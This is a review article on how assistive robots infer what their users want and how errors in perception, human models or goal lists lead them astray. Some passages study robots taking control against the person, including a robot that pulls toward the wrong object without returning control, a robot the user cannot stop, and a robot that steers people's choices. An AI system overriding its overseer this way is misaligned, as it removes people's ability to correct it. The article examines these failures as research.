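# When an assistive agent misreads the person it serves: errors in perceiving the overseer as a source of misalignment

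## How an assistant infers what a person wants, and where it can go wrong

An assistive agent is a robot or program that helps a person towards a goal it hasn't been told in full. Examples include a robot arm that fetches things for someone who cannot reach them and a chatbot that has to guess which file a vague remark refers to. The person the agent serves, who may also correct or stop it, is its overseer. Overseers rarely spell out what they want, so the agent has to estimate it from where they look, how they push a joystick, which muscles they tense, or what they say. Researchers call this intent inference.

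When an agent's estimate of what its overseer wants is wrong, the agent tries to help but works towards something the overseer never wanted, and it may do so with great confidence. Researchers disagree on whether this counts as misalignment, which usually means that an AI system pursues something other than what people want from it. How the error happens is easier to identify, because many of these systems follow the same few steps and use the same two formulas.

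### From behaviour to action

Suppose a robot arm follows its user's eyes, and the user looks at a cup. A camera records an image of the eyes, and a recogniser, the software that labels raw signals, turns the image into an event such as "looked at the cup". The agent also has a human model, its assumption about how a person with a given goal would behave. This model turns the event into probabilities over goals, where the user most likely wants the cup but may want a pill bottle, and then the arm moves.

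How much the recogniser has to do depends on the input. A joystick command arrives as numbers and needs almost no recognition. With signals from the body, the recogniser does most of the inference. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, identifies interpreting these signals as the main difficulty of intent inference, because they are noisy, carry little information, and differ between people and within the same person.

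In shared autonomy, a person and an assisting program control one machine together. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons not to make people state their goals, although that would be simpler. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as how big a bite of food to cut, so no menu could list them all. Earlier studies also suggested that people and robots work together badly when the person has to keep issuing explicit instructions.

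When the person sees the arm move and reacts, their reaction gives the robot new evidence of what they want. This lets the person correct a wrong guess, provided they can tell what the guess is. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* with 25 people on two manipulation tasks. When the robot displayed or announced the goal it had inferred, its guesses matched users' intentions better and users had to correct it less. Showing them the full probability distribution brought no consistent further improvement.

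### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational person

The step from behaviour to probabilities usually runs on Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; P(g \mid a_{1:t-1})}{\sum_{g'} P(a_t \mid s_t, g')\; P(g' \mid a_{1:t-1})}$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $a_t$ is what the person does at step $t$, $a_{1:t}$ is everything they have done through step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the scene, such as where the objects and the arm are. $P(g \mid a_{1:t-1})$ is the probability the agent gave the goal before the latest action (at the first step, this is its prior). $P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$ is the human model, the probability that a person with goal $g$ would take that action in that scene. The sum in the denominator runs over every goal $g'$ on the agent's list and makes the probabilities add up to one. The left side is the posterior, the probability the agent gives the goal after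 seeing the latest action.

A goal becomes more probable when the person does something that someone with that goal would be likely to do. The assistant can validly multiply the likelihoods of successive actions only if those actions are independent of each other given the goal and the scene, a condition that is easy to violate.

The rule has hardly changed since Javdani and colleagues used it in 2017. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an update that they call functionally identical to the one in earlier systems. The rule also appears as part of the standard pipeline in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026).

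The rule is only as good as the human model that feeds it. A common choice is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta\, Q(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q(s,a',g)}}$$

$Q(s,a,g)$ scores how well action $a$, taken in state $s$, serves goal $g$. The sum runs over every action $a'$ the person could have taken. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, so their behaviour gives no information about their goal. When $\beta$ is large, they almost always pick the best action available. With only two options, the chance that they pick the better one depends on $\beta$ times the gap between the options' scores. If this product is 1, they pick the better option 73% of the time; at 2.2 they do so 90% of the time, and at 5, 99%.

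The scores are often very simple. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), they depend on the distance between the person and each task, so the model of the person amounts to assuming that people walk towards what they want.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann model from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best possible. The model is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that, and a wider margin gives a smaller $\beta$. This is a decent argument for using the model when nothing else is known about the person, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. Designers commonly choose $\beta$ themselves. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for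 example, sets it to 5 in simulations of a person steering a robot arm.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, the fullest mathematical model of this situation. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which is set by the human's reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. Only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate function and learns from what the human does. The paper proves that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities, so good results depend heavily on those probabilities being right. The game also assumes that each player observes the other's actions perfectly, so it doesn't cover a robot that misreads a gesture. Later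 work has used the game to study when a robot has reason to accept an order to stop.

### Four faults

A *perception error* is a mistake about what the person did. They looked at the bottle, and the tracker recorded a look at the cup. The agent's ideas about people may be perfectly good; it has fed them a false event. Researchers have long had a name for the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers a reward function from behaviour: *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a formal definition of learning "with imperfect perception". But three years later Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, could still write that noisy sensing had received "scarce attention". Their example was a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a worker, through a camera that cannot always tell a blemished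 onion from a sound one. They put an extra layer between the person and the record:

$$P(o \mid s, g) = \sum_a P(o \mid s, a)\; P(a \mid s, g)$$

The new symbol $o$ is what the sensor recorded, and the sum runs over everything the person may actually have done. The first factor describes the sensor and the second describes the person, so a designer can get one wrong without affecting the other. Suresh and Doshi apply this to whole sequences and also sum over moments when something blocks the camera's view. A real robot arm sorted onions more accurately with this method than with the earlier one. However, the method requires knowing how often the sensor errs, and Suresh and Doshi assume that the robot knows this.

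A *wrong human model* is a mistake about what a person's behaviour means. For example, an eye tracker correctly records that a person looked at a bottle, but the assistant infers that they want it when they were only trying not to knock it over. This is one form of misspecification, a mismatch between the agent's assumptions and the real person. Researchers have proved theorems about how far a small mismatch can distort the inferred goal.

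A less obvious error is to misjudge whether the person is trying to be understood. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) work through a case in which a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. If the person wants shape A, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. If they want shape B, the side and the top are equally good. The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone, so it expects even a perfectly rational builder of B to choose the side half the time. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of A. If the robot initially gave A a 25% probability, it now gives A 40% and completes shape B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top, so someone who wants A has no move that will stop it. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its overseer correct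 it or shut it down, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses actions partly to communicate. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that mistakenly reads a teaching person literally does better than one that mistakenly expects teaching. This suggests that the literal assumption is safer when the robot may be wrong about the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects messages responds more to what the person does, whichever assumption is accurate, and so leaves the person more control. Their exact results cover a special class of games in which a single action can reveal the goal, and neither side's theorems establish how real users behave.

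The third fault is a *goal missing from the list*. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals the agent has listed. If the person wants their glasses but the list contains only a cup and a pill bottle, the agent will split all the probability between those two, however plainly the person stares at the glasses. More evidence does not help, because a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Fu and colleagues stress that in shared autonomy, the true goal has to be in the set before inference can find it. In their system, a large language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, and the robot hands full control back to the person if their commands fit none of the goals.

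The last problem is *interference by a third party*. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who edits warning signs out of a robot's camera images, and it classifies such attacks separately from the robot's own failings. The result can look just like a perception error, but random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, while an attacker can introduce errors that don't.

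An agent can also guess wrong when nothing is broken, because the early part of a movement sometimes doesn't reveal where it is going. Tung and colleagues simulated a user who steers straight for the target apart from some random joystick noise. With five objects placed at random on the table, the inference was correct 88% of the time. With eight, it was correct 25% of the time, and the best layout they found for those eight raised that only to 54%.

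### The cup and the pill bottle

A simple numerical example shows how much damage a perception error can do. A person is initially equally likely to want a cup or a pill bottle. People look at the object they want 90% of the time, and the eye tracker records the wrong object 20% of the time. The tracker records a look at the cup.

If the person wants the cup, the tracker can record a look at the cup in two ways. Either they looked at the cup and the tracker got it right, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or they looked at the bottle and the tracker got it wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.74. If they want the bottle, the total is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The prior was even, so the posterior for the cup is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26), or 74%.

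An agent that ignores its tracker's 20% error rate treats the recorded look as the actual look and becomes 90% confident that the person wants the cup. An agent that accounts for the error reaches only 74%. The system of Tung and colleagues commits to a goal once its posterior reaches a threshold, 0.9 by default. Under that rule, the first agent goes for the cup after one glance, while the second waits for more evidence. Other designs have no threshold and give the machine a larger share of control as its confidence rises.

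This problem gets worse with repeated samples. A tracker takes many samples a second, so one glance can easily produce three records. Suppose all three share the same error, perhaps because the tracker is badly calibrated. An agent that counts them as three independent glances computes 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) and becomes 99.9% confident. It expects to be wrong about once in 730 such cases but is wrong about once in four, because the three records provide no more evidence than one, which supports only 74% confidence.

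The table adds a few variations on the same set-up.

| What happens | Agent's probability for the cup | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded look; agent allows for tracker errors | 74% | 74% |
| One recorded look; agent trusts the tracker | 90% | 74% |
| One glance sampled three times; agent trusts the tracker and counts three looks | 99.9% | 74% |
| Three separate looks with separate tracker errors; agent allows for them | 96% | 96% |
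| One recorded look; agent allows for tracker errors, but this person looks at the wanted object only 60% of the time | 74% | 56% |
| An attacker makes the tracker record "cup" whatever the person does; agent allows only for ordinary errors | 74% | 50% |

Genuine repetition has some value, as the fourth row shows. The fifth row covers a wrong human model, and the sixth covers interference. In both, the agent is overconfident even though it has handled its tracker's ordinary errors correctly.

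An agent can also double count evidence if it infers the goal from the arm's movement after helping to move it. It then treats the effects of its own assistance as evidence for whatever it already believed. Javdani and colleagues warned about this in 2017 and avoided it by updating the agent's estimate of the goal only on the user's commands.

### Two senses of misalignment

Paul Christiano (2018) proposed in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". By this definition, the arm may still be perfectly aligned if it hands over the cup when the person wanted the bottle. Christiano's example is an assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. Knowing more about H's preferences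 would make it a better assistant but wouldn't make it more aligned.

Christiano kept the definition narrow deliberately. He wanted a name for the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing, which he considered more urgent than working out what the right thing is, and likely to need quite different techniques. He granted that a broader definition would also be defensible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for the similar reason that they want to match each risk to its remedies. They reserve "misalignment" for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They call it a "mistake" when the AI did not know that harm would follow, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance. They think ordinary safety engineering, such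 as testing, goes a long way against mistakes, and they do not discuss them further. But that judgement concerns harm on the scale of humanity, so it should not much reassure someone who relies on a robot for their pills.

Other definitions depend on what the system does. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. If the mix-up with the pill bottle is bad enough to count, the arm fails this test whatever it was trying to do. Hubinger keeps "intent aligned" as a separate term and calls what lies between the two capability robustness, an agent's ability to pursue its objective well even in unfamiliar conditions. The scheme is meant to split the overall problem into parts that, if solved, add up to a system that behaves acceptably. Sinha and colleagues,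 who want to list what can go wrong when a robot works in someone's home, also define misalignment by behaviour. They count a robot as misaligned if it tries to pick up a bag of crisps and crushes them.

The first kind of definition is useful for identifying the research problem, and the second for deciding whether to let an agent interact with people. An agent that misreads a person in good faith is usually aligned under the first kind of definition but misaligned under the second.

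When perception is bad enough, it becomes hard to distinguish an assistant that misreads a person from one that is misaligned with them. Christiano noted that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with the person it serves, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. In the cup-and-bottle example, this happens when the tracker errs half the time, since its records then carry no information about the person. If the tracker swapped the two objects every time, the arm would reliably deliver whatever its user did not want, and someone who saw only the arm would struggle to tell it from one designed to be unhelpful.

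Good intentions also offer limited protection, because an assistant that underestimates its chance of error may not ask when it should. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to ask when it is unsure, weighing how much the choice matters and how confident it is against how annoying the question would be. If handing over the wrong object is five times as bad as asking, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 20%. The agent that allows for its tracker's errors puts that chance at 26%, so it asks. The agent that trusts its tracker puts it at 10% after one recorded look, or at about 0.1% after counting the look three times, so it reaches for the cup without asking.

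## A robot arm that helps towards the wrong object

When a robot arm starts moving towards the wrong object, the person at the controls can still pull it back. How hard that is depends on how much control the program has taken. Researchers use the term "arbitration" for the rule that divides control between the person and the program. A small experiment from 2012 shows how much trouble a bad rule can cause.

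### The HERB experiment

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, had people steer HERB, a research robot at Carnegie Mellon University, to grasp objects on a table. A body tracker followed the user's arm, and the robot mixed the user's command with one of its own:

$$\text{robot's action} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

$U$ is the user's input. $P$ is the robot's policy, here the movement it would make towards its guess at the target. The number $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control, ranging from 0, where the user does everything, to 1, where the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa call this policy blending, and many earlier assistance schemes are special cases of it with different choices of $\alpha$.

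The robot set $\alpha$ according to its confidence, which it computed from distance alone:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the user's current pose to the target of the robot's policy, and $D$ is the distance at which confidence drops to zero. If $D$ were 50 centimetres, the robot's confidence would be 0.2 at 40 centimetres and 0.8 at 10. In the timid setting, the robot's share of control rose with confidence but levelled off before the user lost theirs. In the aggressive setting, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum.

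The experimenters told users to reach for the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the robot had the right policy and headed straight for that object. In the other half, it headed for whichever object was closest to the user's pose, which at the start was the wrong one. The position of the target made the task easy or hard. Eight students did all four combinations of policy and difficulty in both settings.

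Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong policy added 30.1 seconds, a hard task added 22.9, and aggressive help added 19.4. Splitting the 30.1 seconds evenly around the average would put tasks at roughly 13 seconds with a right policy and 43 with a wrong one.

The 19.4-second average depends on how often the robot was wrong, which was half the tasks by design. When the robot was wrong, the timid setting was faster on both the easy and the hard task. When it was right, the two settings took about the same time on the easy task, and aggressive help was faster for every user on the hard one. Aggressive help therefore lost time in the tasks where the robot was wrong, and a robot that guessed right nine times out of ten would have produced a very different average. The interaction between aggressiveness and error was statistically significant. It is less clear whether difficulty changes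 that interaction (p = 0.11), and eight people are too few to settle it.

Users mostly preferred whichever setting was faster. All of them favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was helping towards the right object, and they clearly preferred timid help when it was helping towards the wrong one. They were split on easy tasks when the robot had the right object, and some chose timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

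They also said that after seeing the robot go wrong, they did not trust the aggressive setting and could not tell from its motion whether it was right this time. An error therefore makes later tasks harder too, because a user who can't tell a correct movement from a mistaken one has to be ready to resist both. This is one reason to display the robot's guess, as Belsare and colleagues did in 2026.

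Later that year, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) proposed that confidence in the prediction should govern arbitration in general. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), adds that arbitration should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the user is. Both proposals assume that the robot can measure its own confidence reasonably well, which is harder than it sounds.

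### Why closeness is a poor measure of confidence

Distance was a deliberately simple choice, but it can mislead the robot in HERB's own task. Someone reaching for a far object often has to pass a near one. The distance to the near object is smallest as they pass it, so that is when the robot is most confident in the wrong target. The formula ignores direction and history, so a hand sweeping past a bottle gets the same score as a hand slowing down to grasp it.

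Some systems measure the distance from the robot's hand instead of the person's, and so count the robot's own help as evidence for its guess.

The obvious replacement is the posterior probability of the leading goal, which does use the whole history of the person's commands. But it fails badly when the person wants something that is not on the robot's list, like the glasses in the earlier example. A person who wanted the bottle might take the path towards the glasses one time in a thousand, and a person who wanted the cup one time in a hundred thousand. Both goals explain the path very poorly, but the bottle still gets a posterior probability of 99%.

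Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, using a simulated arm that moved along the best possible path to a goal the robot did not know. The posterior for one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, so a rule that divides control by posterior would have left the user with no control, although the user had done nothing wrong. Zurek and colleagues conclude that any rule based only on the posterior would fail in a similar way. They considered distance more robust, but it also failed in their tests because the path to the unknown goal ran close to a known one.

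### The drawer the robot did not know about

*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a person steering a real robot arm towards a drawer to open it. The robot uses standard Bayesian inference with blending and has only two possible targets, a roll of tape and a notepad that lies next to the drawer.

The drawer and the notepad are both in front of the arm, so at first the robot's help moves it the right way, and the robot becomes steadily more confident that the person wants the notepad. When the paths to the two objects diverge, the person steers towards the drawer while the robot pulls towards the notepad. The arm gets stuck between the two commands, and the robot does not give control back.

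Under the blending formula, if the person and the robot each have half the control and push equally hard in opposite directions, their inputs cancel out. In principle, the person's resistance is excellent evidence that the robot is wrong. But the robot cannot use it properly, because it still treats a push towards the drawer as better evidence that the person wants the notepad beside it than that they want the tape.

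This failure is one illustration, and Jonnavittula and Losey do not measure how often it happens. But they argue that something like it is inevitable over months of use, because people will eventually reach for things their robot did not predict.

### Returning control when no goal fits

Zurek and colleagues designed their system, CASA (Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy), for this situation. Designers who use the noisily rational model usually fix the person's reliability, $\beta$, in advance. CASA estimates it separately for each known goal, by asking how competent the person would have to be if that were really what they wanted:

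$$\hat{\beta}_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\lambda + \text{excess cost})}$$

The excess cost is what the person has wasted so far, if $g$ is their goal. It equals the cost of the path already taken, plus the cost of the lowest-cost way to finish, minus the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start. For a goal that is just a location, cost can be the distance from it, summed along the path. $t$ is the number of time steps, and including it keeps the person from looking worse merely because they have been acting for longer. $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the arm's action can vary, and $\lambda$ is a constant that comes from the prior on $\beta$ and keeps the estimate finite when the person moves perfectly.

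The robot still uses Bayes' rule to pick the leading goal, but that goal's $\hat\beta$ decides how much control the robot takes. The robot's share of control is $1 - 1/\hat\beta$ when $\hat\beta$ is above 1, and zero otherwise. At 2 the robot gets half the control, and at 4 it gets three quarters. Even the leading goal can leave the robot with no control, because $\hat\beta$ measures how well the goal explains the movement in absolute terms. If every $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that it is missing a goal, asks for demonstrations, and learns a cost function for the new task from them.

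Eleven people tested CASA early in the pandemic, so they steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. The three tasks were to reach a goal in the robot's repertoire, to reach one outside it, and to pour out a cup, a skill the robot did not have. Each person worked under three conditions: no help, distance-based blending, and CASA.

On the known goal, CASA did no worse than blending, within the margins the researchers set, and users needed significantly less effort with it than with no help (p < 0.0001). On the two unknown tasks, before any learning, users made smaller errors with CASA than with blending (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005). Their results were about the same as with no help, as one would expect when the robot leaves control to the user.

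Blending did better on one measure in the pouring task, producing smoother, more economical movements. This was apparently because it forced users to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring. Someone who evaluated an assistive arm only by the quality of its motion could therefore mistake this failure for success.

CASA's drawbacks mostly affect the user. The robot doesn't help with a new task until it has learned it, which took five demonstrations per task in the study. After that, users needed less effort to reach the new goal than without help, and pouring improved more broadly. But users rated every method poorly on the unknown tasks, including CASA before learning, and did not count being left alone as assistance.

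A more serious problem is that CASA may mistake an extremely noisy operator with a known goal for someone doing something new, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge. It would then withdraw its help. Most of the eleven participants were technically minded people in their twenties, so the study provides little evidence about users with a tremor or a very limited interface. These users need the help most, but their noisy input might cause CASA to withdraw it.

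Jonnavittula and Losey pursue the same goal with a robot that starts without a list of tasks. It stores the user's past sessions, learns to continue movements that resemble them, and trains a separate classifier to distinguish familiar behaviour from distorted copies of it. When the classifier does not recognise what the person is doing, the robot returns control to them. In simulation, an alternative that relied on the learned policy's own certainty instead of a separate classifier was so sensitive to small deviations that it rarely helped, even with a task it had seen five times.

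This method matched the Bayesian system on the known targets in a test with ten users on a real arm. After six demonstrations it could take the lead in opening the drawer. Until then the user does the work, much as with CASA, but here the demonstrations are just ordinary use of the arm. Jonnavittula and Losey note that their method ignores how people adapt to the robot. Once users trust it to recognise a task, they may stop giving input, which leaves it less information for recognising the task.

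### Helping without choosing a goal

The robot described so far first predicts the person's goal and then decides how strongly to act on it. Researchers call this predict-then-act. A cautious version rarely pushes hard towards the wrong object, but it gives no help while the person's intention is unclear, which can be for most of the way to the object.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed to skip the choice. Their robot looks for the action that is best on average over everything the person might want:

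$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g)\; C(s,a,g)$$

$P(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $C(s,a,g)$ is the cost that would remain if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ and the goal were $g$. An exact solution would also have to account for everything the robot might learn later, which is too much to compute. Hindsight optimisation instead calculates each remaining cost as if the goal were already known.

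If three objects stand in a row at the far side of a table, the robot moves forwards at once, because that is right for all of them. Its leftward and rightward movements largely cancel until the person's commands favour one side. A wrong leading guess does limited damage here, because the other goals still influence the movement in proportion to their probability.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, includes two experiments in which people steered a robot arm. In the first, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Hindsight optimisation was faster than blending (p = 0.006) and required less joystick input (p = 0.021). One user learned to let the robot do most of the work and gave no input in one of the three directions of movement,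 since the robot's help in that direction suited every object.

Users felt less in control with the new method than with blending (p = 0.007). They also leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method). This lean was not statistically significant, but the researchers had expected the opposite. Some users who preferred blending spent much of their time opposing the robot's movements, even in directions where it was moving as it would have if it had known their goal. In those cases the robot's way of reaching the object differed from theirs, and better intent inference would not have fixed that.

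The second experiment tested eating, which people with assistive arms tend not to attempt because it takes so much effort. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a joystick to position a fork over one of three bites of food on a plate, and the analysis included 22 of them. They had said aloud which bite they wanted, so the experimenters could check whether they got it. Blending gave no help until its confidence in one bite passed a threshold, and its completion times did not differ significantly from those of direct control. Hindsight optimisation was faster than both (p < 0.001). It also got people their chosen bite more often than direct control (p = 0.021) and more often than blending, though the difference from blending was barely significant (p = 0.0498).

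A fully autonomous arm was faster still, but it chose the bite for the person, so its speed is a poor measure of how well it assisted them.

Averaging over goals does not solve the drawer problem. If the person wants something that is not on the list, the robot averages over wrong goals and, as Zurek and colleagues point out, will still interfere. Hindsight optimisation also simplifies planning by treating the goal as already known, so the robot assigns no value to actions that would only help it find out what the goal is.

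### Robots that make intentions easier to read

Some designs do look for that information, and they are most attractive when the person's input provides little of it. Many people with severe motor impairments cannot use a joystick and instead steer with a head array, a headrest with three switches. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) tested a version in which the back switch cycled through seven control modes, and the left and right switches moved the arm one way or the other within the current mode. Such commands reveal little about the goal, and some reveal nothing. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, moving the arm sideways helps show which one the person wants, but moving it up or down does not.

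Gopinath and Argall's robot therefore picks the mode in which the user's next movement would be most informative. For each direction the arm can move, the program simulates a push and predicts how the probability of each goal would change. It scores the direction by the highest predicted probability, its lead over the second highest, the overall spread of the probabilities, and how quickly they would continue to diverge. Users request the chosen mode with a button and can switch out of it at any time.

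Eight people tried the feature on a reaching task with five objects and on a task that involved pouring out a cup and putting it down. When they used the head array, the feature significantly reduced the number of button presses, but with a joystick the requests for help offset the reduction. Completion time did not differ significantly, and each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute. People succeeded less often with the feature (148 of 160 trials, 92.5%) than without it (94 of 96, 97.9%), though 14 failures are too few to read much into. Users preferred having the feature overall, but only half called it the more user-friendly option, and they often requested a mode and left it without making any movement. Gopinath and Argall suspect that users did not understand how steering in that mode would help the robot.

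Under the study's arbitration settings, the robot began to help when the leading goal's probability reached 1.2 divided by the number of goals, and it got its maximum share of the control, 70%, at 1.4 divided by that number. With five objects, those thresholds are 24% and 28%, so the robot could hold most of the control when, by its own estimate, its leading goal was probably wrong. The low thresholds were meant to bring help early, but they also let a misreading at the start have a large effect on the arm.

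A newer approach changes what the robot does rather than how the person steers. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points, situations in which different goals call for different next moves. They score a situation $s$ by adding up the disagreements between every pair of goals:

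$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\; \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probabilities of a person's next actions if they have goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. The score is zero if the person would make the same move whatever their goal. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses an action that both advances the task and makes it more likely that the person will face a choice that helps reveal their goal.

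In a shared kitchen with 30 possible recipes, a person might be making a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the ingredients that both dishes use and leaves the person to do the step that reveals which dish it is. If they put the kale in the pan rather than the bowl, the robot can infer that they are making a stew. The fetched ingredients are useful either way, so a wrong guess at this stage wastes little. In simulation, the robot identified the goal earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did, and the researchers also demonstrated the approach on real robots.

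They tested the same idea in hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker steers a person towards places where their movements reveal their strategy, and catches them sooner. So the technique can work without the person's cooperation or even their knowledge. That is convenient for someone who cannot easily speak, but it means the robot arranges their choices in order to learn from them. A cooking robot that always takes the generic jobs may not suit everyone either. The method also assumes that the person's goal is on the robot's list of possible goals and that they stick to it.

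### Changes of mind and corrections

People sometimes change goals, and a robot that has collected a lot of evidence for the old goal will be slow to notice the new one. Gopinath and Argall simulated 500 trials in which the goal could change mid-trial. A predictor that treated the whole movement as an attempt to reach one goal was right 59% of the time, compared with 87% for two methods that allowed for changes.

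A robot that allows for changes of goal must also decide how much of the past to forget. Chopped vegetables are still useful if a salad becomes a stew, but a filled blender isn't. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot several versions of the person's history, each keeping only some of their actions. As long as at least one version fits a known way to reach some goal, the robot carries on. When none fits, it infers that the person has changed their mind. It then looks for past actions that could also belong to a new goal, starting with those common to many recipes, and plans its next moves from there.

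The simulation covered all 870 ordered pairs of the 30 recipes, and the simulated person changed recipes once per trial. The robot found the new goal sooner than a Bayesian method that relies mainly on recent actions, and the robot and person together wasted fewer steps. This held even when the simulated person made a mistake in 10% of their steps. The only test with a real person was a single run in which one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian method did not detect it until the last step.

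The convenience is still limited. In the experimental kitchen, the person had to name each action aloud, the person and robot took strict turns, and the robot needed 2 to 5 seconds to plan each move. The robot also needs a complete list of goals. If the person wanted something that was not on the list, the robot would treat this as a change of mind and search the list for the new goal.

When the person grabs the arm and moves it, the robot gets much more direct evidence that something is wrong. Most research on learning from such corrections uses the path of the correction, either as a demonstration of what to do or as a sign that the person prefers the new path to the old one. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* whether the moment when people step in is informative too.

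Wang and colleagues had data from 120 people, each of whom supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a shape into a hole of the matching colour. The robot was sometimes slightly off and sometimes aimed for the wrong hole. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script. The researchers used the participants' 3,585 corrections to train two models. One predicts when a person would intervene if the goal were a given hole. The other predicts the goal from where the person first grasped the arm and which way they pushed.

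For corrections that began before 90% of the movement was complete, the two models together located the goal better than either did alone. The robot could therefore respond while the correction was still under way. When the data also included corrections that began later, adding timing made the estimate worse than using grasp and direction alone. Timing also did not help when the robot could see where the person let go of the arm, because people usually let go right at the goal.

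People often waited until near the end of the movement to correct the robot, and early corrections were so rare that Wang and colleagues did not analyse them separately. A robot that treats silence as agreement would therefore count most of its movement towards the wrong hole as approved. Early corrections are ambiguous too, because the group's previous study found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

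The data are also evidence against the usual noisily rational model, in which people become more likely to intervene as the robot's path gets less efficient. A model that also used features such as the direction and steadiness of the robot's motion predicted interventions better, especially when the data included late ones. All of these tests used recorded data, so nobody has yet shown that a robot helps people more if it takes the timing of their interventions into account. Correcting the robot also requires physically grabbing the arm, which many people who need an assistive arm cannot do.

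### Goal lists that grow

Most of these methods still rely on a fixed list of goals, the weakness that caused the drawer deadlock. The most direct attempt to remove it is Fu and colleagues' system, in which a language model keeps generating new goals. The robot queries the model many times in parallel, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and stops when it estimates that another answer would have at least a 95% chance of falling into an existing group.

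Goals that came up only once get dropped. That keeps the list short, but it means the robot is still likely to miss unusual wishes, such as putting the sponge in the microwave.

The robot protects against this by acting weakly. It provides no help until its probability for one goal exceeds 80%, and even then its share of control is only 10%. It also caps the probability at 95%, so it never becomes certain. A wrong guess therefore opposes the user's joystick commands only slightly, and the user can easily overcome it.

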